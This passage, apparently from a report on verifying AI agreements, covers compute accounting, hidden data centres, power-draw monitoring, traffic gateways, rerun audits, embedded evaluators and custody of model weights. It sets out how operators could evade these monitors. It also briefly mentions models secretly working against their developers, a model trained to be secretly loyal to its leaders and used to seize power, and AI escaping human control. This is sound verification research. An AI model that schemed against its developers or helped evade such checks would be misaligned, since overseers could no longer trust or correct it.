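Even a count accurate to within one per cent could leave room for cheating, because one per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, four times what Alder used. Lost paperwork, broken chips and honest mistakes could easily produce a gap of that size, and inspectors would have to decide whether it was worth accusing anyone.

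### Finding a hidden site

Investigators can also look for the buildings that house the chips. The table shows what each size of site looks like from outside (Koopmanschap and Barten) and how quickly it could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP using 8-bit arithmetic (Scher and colleagues).

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Visible signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant and power lines | 3 hours |
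| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |
| 16 | 0.016 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

Satellite pictures become unreliable for finding sites smaller than roughly ten megawatts. A ten-megawatt site can fit into 2,000 square metres, where its cooling towers look odd on such a small building. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment no longer stands out.

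The evidence for this limit is thin because it comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. They can help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. But there are probably 335 to 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. The smaller ones are also hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

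The threshold determines how much a hidden site matters. If the aim is to prevent another run the size of Alder's, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s poses little threat, because it would need almost ten years at the practical speed. A site with 10,000 could finish in just under a year, and investigators would have a fair chance of finding it first. If the agreement forbids anything above 10²⁴ FLOP, the site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in less than two weeks.

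Birch could also disguise a larger site by putting the chips inside an aluminium smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, which already have heavy power lines and steady demand. The largest cryptocurrency mines in the United States can draw 500 megawatts, ten times what Alder's training chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think investigators could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though hiding the larger one would be difficult. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors into smelters and other heavy users of electricity to look for hidden chips.

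If Alder and Birch are companies in the same country, their government can order them to declare their chips, compare the answers with Nvidia's sales records and send the police to a suspicious warehouse. If they are in rival countries, Birch's government may be hiding the chips itself. Alder's side would then depend on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and whatever inspections Birch's government had agreed to. Even a secret state project needs a supply of chips, which could expose it, but a site with 1,000 chips is easier to hide than one with 100,000 because far fewer people are involved who might talk.

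A complete record of new chips would gradually make hidden ones less of a problem, because Birch couldn't replace the chips it had hidden before the agreement, and AI chips typically last only a few years. But better training methods could more than offset these losses. If half of Birch's hidden chips failed within three years while compute needs kept falling threefold a year, the remaining half could do work that would have taken more than thirteen times the original number of hidden chips at the start.

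## Can rivals check what the chips are used for?

If inspectors located all of Birch's chips, they would still need to know what the chips were doing. The same 50,000 H100s could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or testing a model for dangerous abilities, and the racks would look much the same from the aisle. An agreement might limit training but allow the other two uses.

Inspectors could tell the difference by reading Birch's code and examining its weights, but Birch guards both from its rivals. Records of chip use can also reveal state secrets. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the records could show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

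### Transparency against security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a conflict between transparency and security has repeatedly undermined arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating risky without making the monitored side much easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

In their model, one side may cheat and the other watches. Suppose Birch is considering a secret project that has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period. If it hasn't succeeded by then, Alder discovers it with probability τ. The attempt costs Birch *k*. Success is worth *G* more to Birch than being caught and punished, and Birch loses *S*, the benefits of the deal, once Alder knows about the project. Leaving aside the lower value of later rewards, Birch complies if

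[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

With invented values of λ = 0.1, *S* = 200, *G* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, the deal holds only if τ is at least 39 per cent. If satellites and spies give Alder only a 20 per cent chance, it needs inspections as well. But Alder may learn from the inspections how to copy Birch's methods or sabotage its data centres. If that danger outweighs the benefits of the deal, Birch will keep the inspectors out even if it has no secret project.

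Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq no longer had forbidden weapons to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on German promises without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they expected to reveal little.

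Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the politics is so difficult because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The test-ban talks of 1963 fit both explanations. Daley recounts that on-site inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and that Khrushchev offered three a year while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific finding. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

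A limit on the number of large data centres would resemble the warship agreement, since the buildings are visible to satellites. A limit on what the chips are used for would be more like controlling biological weapons, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a pathogen. Inspectors would have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment.

Better instruments may not solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach if it also improves espionage. Daley describes how this could become a vicious circle in AI. Birch restricts its data because it fears what Alder might infer from them, now or years later with better software. Alder then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes Birch more fearful.

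Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that information about whether Birch complied can be separated from all other information, and so that Birch can check what the inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and says it is still conjecture whether it can work against a hostile state. Most of the technical methods below are attempts to achieve filterability.

### Inspectors, cameras and cables

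Physical inspection needs the least preparation. Inspectors can count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which include short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

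People or cameras can see which cables connect a chip to other chips, though not what the chip is calculating, so rivals could check a limit on those connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for customers, but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs.

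For Alder's model, a group of 128 H100s could produce about 26,000 tokens a second, which takes less than 1 megabit per second to send. Inspectors could therefore cap each group's connection at 10 megabits per second without customers noticing. At that speed, sending a single one-terabyte update to another group would take more than nine days, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands of updates.

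Inspectors would not need to see any code, and the method requires only minor changes to existing technology. But researchers are looking for ways to train with far less communication, and each group can still train something on its own. At the practical speed used earlier, 128 H100s would take 74 years to match Alder's original run, but only about seven and a half months to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI group's draft treaty.

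### What electric current reveals

A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable can measure the chip's work without reading any data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. During the recordings, the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work.

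During training, a chip briefly draws less current each time it updates the weights, because this step mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory. The dip doesn't occur when the chip is processing customers' requests. Gargiulo and Kulp's software used patterns of this kind to reach the 97 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier.

They then tried to evade it by disguising training in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three, and it caught at least 99 per cent of the samples for three of the four. The most effective disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and mix this work with fake customer requests. The software caught this between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in current raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed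 training by 28 to 69 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, by Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne, describes a different method, in which inspectors record what the operator's permitted work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. They need no examples of cheating, so they don't have to guess every disguise in advance.

Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 short bursts of training hidden among customer requests, usually within about three seconds.

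The permitted work has to be recorded honestly, but Birch controls the chip during the recording. The software sets its alarm threshold from one part of the recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 samples in that part, detection of one type of hidden training fell to zero, and no false alarm revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, then test the monitor with hidden training of their own.

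Permitted work can also cause false alarms. If the inspectors forget to record one permitted activity, the alarm may sound whenever the chip does it. Recordings from a single day also matched later days poorly. In one rough check, software using them flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work when it ran on other days.

The main continuous test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and the chip was idle for most of that time. If 50,000 chips raised alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 5,000 an hour. One alarm is far too few to establish the true rate, but it shows why a result on a single chip is weak evidence about a whole data centre. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million weights.

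### How much work could a power meter miss?

To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors need to know how much work the chips did as well as what kind. They can't reliably calculate the amount by dividing a data centre's energy use by the energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which Birch controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how far a cheater could exploit this. Suppose Birch declares work that fills half the capacity of its chips. An honest run might use anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy per operation, so the inspectors must accept a total based on 1.2. Birch runs the declared work at 0.8 and has 0.4 units per operation left over. If hidden operations cost 0.5 units each, it can hide

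0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

of its chips' full capacity without using suspicious amounts of power. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which in this example it does. Uncertainty about cooling and idle power would give Birch more room.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate from measurements of Nvidia A100 chips that inspectors with only a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster number format. It is a deliberately cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. The upper limit falls to 0.059 times if inspectors can also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions and other restrictions apply.

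If those shares held for Birch's 50,000 chips, a power meter alone could miss the work of at least 20,500 of them. With the tightest restrictions, it could still miss the work of 2,950. At their practical speed, 2,950 H100s would take more than three years to match Alder's original training run but only about ten days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Power meters could therefore help enforce a high threshold, but enforcing a low one would require much more than meters.

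### Recording what enters and leaves

Hashing all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world could help trace copies of weights, and it would also give inspectors evidence of what the chips were doing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to design the equipment for this so that neither side has to trust the other's computers.

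Birch might hide a message in the timing of its data packets or in spare fields of their address labels, where a later check of the contents would miss it. The proposed gateway therefore sends packets on its own schedule and overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that both sides generate together. Birch also needs to know that the inspectors receive only hashes, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives Birch a copy of everything sent to them.

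The gateway is meant to stop the results of a forbidden job from leaving unnoticed, but it would not stop Birch from running the job. It depends on guards having already ruled out secret radios, extra cables and smuggled drives, and it can't remove a message hidden in the ordinary contents of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

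### Reports from the chip

AI chips already report their own power use, temperature and speed. These reports are useful if the operator is honest. But Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator controls the software that reads them, so a dishonest operator could invent the numbers or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one.

Chips with stronger built-in security could sign a record of their work so that the operator couldn't alter it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues expect this to give the clearest view of what chips are doing. But both sides would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. If Nvidia built the feature, Beijing might suspect that it also reported to Washington, while Washington might fear that Chinese engineers could extract the chip's secret key. Existing chips might need replacing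 if their security proved too weak.

Another option is a small guard computer attached to each AI chip. It could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control the chip's communication with other chips. A sealed case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. As MIRI notes, the guard does much less than the AI chip, so it may be easier to secure.

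### Protected places to compute

Confidential computing, which can protect weights from a data centre's staff, could also protect Birch's secrets from inspectors. Both sides would first approve a checking program. Birch would then encrypt its code, data and weights and send them to the protected chip, where the program would examine them. The inspectors would receive only the result, such as "matches the declaration".

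The inspectors would still need to know that the hardware worked as claimed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for sabotage during design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker, and a software update can't repair such sabotage.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by a large group led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides verify. A small one might be enough, because it would only check samples of work done elsewhere. Both sides could inspect its hardware and guard the building together, which is more realistic than doing so at every data centre in both countries. But the site would receive both sides' most valuable secrets, so a breach there would be unusually damaging.

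### Rerunning a random sample

The most direct check on a declaration is to repeat some of the work. It could go like this:

1. Birch divides its work into segments, such as one hour on one server, and records the program, the inputs and the results of each.
2. It gives the inspectors a hash of every record, so that it can't change the records later.
3. The inspectors choose segments at random.
4. Birch sends the records of those segments to the trusted data centre, which checks them against the hashes.
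5. The data centre repeats the work and compares the results.

If a fraction *p* of the segments is falsely declared, one random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If 1 per cent of segments are false, the chance that at least one of 300 checks finds a false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This chance hardly depends on the total number of segments. A ten-week run on Birch's 6,250 eight-chip servers contains 10.5 million server-hours, but 300 checks are still enough. Two servers in the trusted data centre could repeat those 300 hours in a little over six days.

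One per cent may be too generous, because for a run like Alder's it equals 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the MIRI group's draft treaty would allow. If Birch falsified only a tenth as much, 300 checks would have a 26 per cent chance of finding any of it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise this to 96 per cent. Eight trusted servers could run those checks in about 17 days.

These probabilities assume that Birch recorded all the work its chips did. If it leaves out a forbidden job, the inspectors can repeat every segment in the record and find nothing wrong. So they also have to check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were available, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting".

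Birch could try to defeat the accounting by padding its declarations. It might say a permitted job took ten hours when an efficient program could do it in six, then use the other four for something else. To catch this, the inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast each job ought to run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Power meters can reduce the room for padding, within the limits that Kimpson and colleagues found.

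Birch must also be unable to predict or influence which segments are checked, and each check of a false segment must detect that it is false. If the checks detect only half of the false segments examined, the chance that 300 checks find at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent when 1 per cent of segments are false.

False segments are hard to recognise because two runs of the same program can give slightly different answers even when the operator is honest. Chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a language model normally picks each word with some randomness. *DiFR* (2025) addresses this problem for models that answer customers. The operator declares the model, its settings and the starting number for its random choices. The inspectors then recompute the answers and test statistically whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. Larger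 differences suggest that the operator used another model or other settings.

Repeating part of a large training run is harder because each server depends on updates from thousands of others. Birch would have to keep those updates too, or the inspectors would have to capture them from the cables inside the data centre.

Even a perfect match shows only that Birch declared its work truthfully, so someone still has to decide whether the work was allowed. That is fairly easy if the rule limits FLOP and much harder if it bans new training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training code and data, but notes that it may be hard to define in an agreement which improvements in data are forbidden. The review would also miss research on small secret clusters, and Birch could later use the results elsewhere.

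### Prototypes and test sites in 2026

Some of this equipment is at the laboratory stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the employees' open letter of July 2026, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it was building on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with *DiFR*'s method of rechecking answers. Amodo also supplied the H200 hardware for both experiments on electric current.

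The same article describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its findings more useful than a demonstration by the builders. However, the article is the companies' own account of work in progress, and the test is much smaller and easier than monitoring a data centre with 50,000 chips owned by a hostile state.

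### Four assessments of what is ready

Four groups have reviewed the whole range of verification methods. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate "layers": security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any of them might catch a cheater who got past the others. The Oxford group asks which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart, of MIRI, estimate how ready individual methods are.

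| Assessment | Usable now | Possible within a few years | Still unproven or very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, though their effectiveness is unclear; intelligence work | Network taps and sensors fitted to existing chips, if research succeeds | Chip and sensor methods that a determined state can't get around |
| Oxford group (2025) | Checking projects in which states pool their resources | Rules on what data centres compute | Detailed rules for AI weapons |
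| Scher and Thiergart (dated 2024, released more widely in 2025) | Physical inspections | One type of guard computer | Trusted sites for rerunning work; recognising work from outside when a state is trying to disguise it |

The fourth review, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 24 November and has American and Chinese authors. It sorts the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which vary in maturity. It concludes that finding practical arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing and work with governments and industry. The joint authorship is valuable in itself because it gives Beijing less reason to dismiss the work as an American plan.

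The groups differ partly because they address different problems. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months. The Oxford group assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that methods will improve quickly and that spies and soldiers will use the same technology. It still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years, by installing special monitoring hardware in the centres and building the shared data centre.

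Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that states could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. MIRI repeated in a March 2026 summary that inspections could begin almost immediately. This is technically plausible, but it relies on the kind of access that states refused in Coe and Vaynman's cases. Better technology would matter most to governments that want an agreement but won't let a rival's inspectors look closely at their data centres.

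The 2026 experiments are consistent with the Oxford group's view that rules on data-centre work could not be verified in 2025 but could become verifiable. They show that some parts of a verification system work on single chips and small models, against cheating strategies the researchers devised themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People can also look inside a company and report only some of what they see. Amodei said the embedded evaluators he proposed in September 2026 should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI, which had promised evaluators the same employee-like access, said they should have editorial independence.

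The negotiations soon ran into the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at a competitor at the same time. The information that shows whether a model is dangerous may also show how the company built it, so removing trade secrets can also remove evidence about the danger. Anthropic said the report of tight control did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

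On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined cuts, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was cut. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, who work for an authority with legal powers, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

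METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

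OpenAI took longer, and in October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, the dismissals may have weakened a source of evidence that Baker and colleagues consider ready to use.

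On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside the company and whether monitoring would reveal it.

Apollo can see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman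 promised.

These agreements give outsiders a much closer look at safety practices than they had before September. They are less useful to a rival that wants to check a limit on training. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare the two companies by the same standards, but the published terms don't require it to account for every chip or training run. If Birch admitted evaluators on similar terms, they could report honestly on every project they saw and still miss one running in another of its data centres.

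## Who should hold the weights and compute?

Embedded evaluators can report what a developer does with its model, but the developer still decides what to do. An agreement could leave that power with Alder and Birch, or give it to a government, a group of states or a custodian. The arrangements differ in who can run, copy, change and delete the weights, and these need not be the same people. Alder's customers, for instance, can run its model but can't copy, change or delete the weights.

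| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can copy the weights | Who can change them | Who can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer keeps its own weights, with outside monitoring | The developer and its customers, within agreed limits | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developers merge into one national project | The project, on terms its government accepts | Project staff with enough access | The project | The project or its government |
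| Several states run a joint project | The members, as their agreement allows | The host site and any member that receives a copy | Anyone with a copy | All the holders together |
| A custodian stores encrypted weights, and three of five parties must consent to their use | Any three of the five | Possibly whoever controls the machine that runs the model | Any three of the five | Any three of the five, by destroying their parts of the key |

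The table assumes that nobody has a hidden copy. It also leaves out the operator of the data centre, who can switch off the chips in any of the four arrangements.

### Leaving the weights with their developers

Most current proposals let developers keep their weights and add outside checks. In October 2026, Sam Altman described such a future to OpenAI's staff, in which an international body modelled on the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much compute the world uses, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. He also described a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could cut its rivals off from chips. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* notes that he called the single-company outcome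 terrible and seemed to favour the international body.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started with smaller steps. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes negotiations in September over a contract that would let OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's commercial models remotely, without either receiving the other's weights. The two companies and Google also plan a self-regulatory body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

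A government can control who uses a model without holding the weights. When officials delayed GPT-5.6 in June, Altman told his staff the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

Having several independent holders of weights and compute makes it harder for one person or government to control everything. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The company said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Voices Support For Rival Anthropic’s Position On Military AI Safeguards*. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, while OpenAI signed its own deal with the department, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI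 just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Anthropic could refuse because it held its own weights, but the Pentagon could turn to a competitor, which limited the refusal's effect.

The drawback is that Alder and Birch both keep everything they need to race each other. Each must also defend its own weights, and a thief needs to steal from only one of them.

### Brundage's case for merging

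In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, makes the fullest case for a merger. He proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. Companies and countries would gradually join a single civilian project, bringing their best people, chips and methods.

The members would first build data centres that meet SL5, so that nobody could remove the weights unless many people openly agreed. They would then work together on safety before pooling their compute and trade secrets to train more capable models. Brundage insists on this order because combining everyone's secrets before the project was secure would expose them all to theft. Finally, the project would distribute weaker versions of its models around the world.

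He argues that competition wastes scarce talent. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company today, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. A merger would also give developers what he calls breathing room, because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop to solve a safety problem without losing its lead. A small rival couldn't catch up even if it ignored safety completely.

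The merged companies' lead would depend on who stays outside. If only American companies merged, the best Chinese open-weight developers might be about six months behind, based on the earlier estimate. Brundage therefore wants China to join eventually, although he has no firm plan for how.

Pooling compute could also speed up AI. If Alder and Birch combined their chips, they would have 100,000 H100s and could repeat Alder's original training run in five weeks. Or they could train for ten weeks and use twice the compute of the original run, an increase that would take about five months at the fivefold yearly growth rate. Brundage expects progress to accelerate when the members pool their resources, and he considers this the most dangerous stage if they handle it carelessly. A merger would slow development only if the members agreed to use their lead to work on safety.

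Brundage recognises that a single project could concentrate power. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading decisions about it widely. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and the level of acceptable risk, and the most serious decisions would need approval from many parties. People chosen at random might make some of these decisions, because a member with a secret project of its own could otherwise vote to delay the shared project while it caught up. He admits that the idea still lacks a detailed plan and isn't sure it is the right one.

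### Doubts about a single Western project

Tom and Rose, writing for the research organisation Forethought, considered what would happen if all Western developers merged or all but the leader shut down. They think it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

Tom and Rose accept that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. Suppose three developers each have a 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A single project with the same defences would face a 10 per cent risk, or more if its greater value attracted more serious attacks, as they expect. They also think the government could provide or require strong security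 at several companies. Halving each company's risk to 5 per cent would reduce the combined risk to about 14 per cent, which is most of the reduction a merger would bring.

A merger's effect on racing is also uncertain. It would end competition between Western companies, but regulation might restrain that competition too, and competition sometimes encourages companies to look safer than their rivals. A larger American lead over China could make it easier to pause, but China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the merged project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

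One commenter on the analysis argued that the most important consideration was that centralisation would slow progress enormously. Tom and Rose had counted bureaucracy mainly as a threat to the American lead, but they replied that it was reasonable to treat delay as an advantage. They would still rather slow down selectively than have a less competent project.

Tom and Rose worry mainly about what the people in charge of a single project might do. With several developers, experts at one company can spot and expose wrongdoing at another, and each company has a commercial reason to sell its best model. A single project would have neither check. Its leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves, or train a model to be secretly loyal to them and, in the worst case, use it to seize power. Tom and Rose ask what would make such a powerful project obey a charter that forbade all this.

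This is a serious problem for Brundage's plan, because spreading out the votes doesn't help if the people who run the machines ignore the result. But whether a merger is better overall depends on which danger seems greater. Tom and Rose put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was much higher, and that only a merged project would slow down, could accept their account of the risks and still favour a merger. Tom and Rose also say they would reconsider if it proved impossible to secure or regulate several projects.

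They suggest ways to make either arrangement safer. A single project could be limited to training and safety-testing models, which private companies would then adapt and sell. If there were several developers, the leader might have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with up to a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. For Alder, the limit would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule would keep Alder from getting too far ahead, but it would also create more copies of the weights to guard.

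A national project could still work with rival states. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that it consider developing verification technology with other countries. In 1988, while still competing to build nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic instruments for checking compliance with a limit on nuclear tests.

### A project shared by several states

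Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and received levels of access based on what they paid. He thinks full nationalisation is unlikely because the government would have to buy the companies for trillions of dollars or seize them.

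Belfield ranks his allied project against private and national ones on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding rivalry. He ranks a national project first for security and private companies first for feasibility, with the allied project last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

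He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage. If Alder and Birch belonged to rival states, the allied project would include Alder and compete with Birch. It could make Alder's side safer and more accountable, but the two sides would still be racing.

A joint project might also increase the number of copies. The 2025 version of Belfield's paper notes that member states may want their own copies of the trained weights, and suggests the project could transfer them to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. Each recipient could then fine-tune the model, and each would be another target for thieves. Keeping the weights at one site and giving members remote access would avoid the extra copies, but members would have to trust the host country not to cut them off.

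That fear of dependence motivates a proposal for a project without either superpower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses "bridge powers", its term for countries with substantial AI talent and compute but too little to compete at the frontier alone. These countries could pool their resources in a few core facilities and share the costs and benefits.

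The memo counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with more than a million in the United States. If 79,000 H100s could all work together, they could match Alder's original run in a little over six weeks. A run five times as large would take 31 weeks, so the partnership would soon need more chips. The European Union planned five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but most of the chips would come from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues also project that the cost of the largest training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

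They are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

The blueprint leaves the members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. Each option would let a very different group of people copy and change the models. The plan could protect middle powers from being cut off by Washington or Beijing, and its supporters hope it would encourage more responsible development elsewhere. But it would also add another frontier developer, which is a disadvantage if the goal is to control copies.

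### A key that no single party holds

A custodian could also store encrypted weights that it cannot decrypt alone. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 can divide the decryption key into five parts, so that any three can recover the key but fewer than three reveal nothing about it.

The method hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is the number 42. A computer chooses two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and uses them to form

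f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

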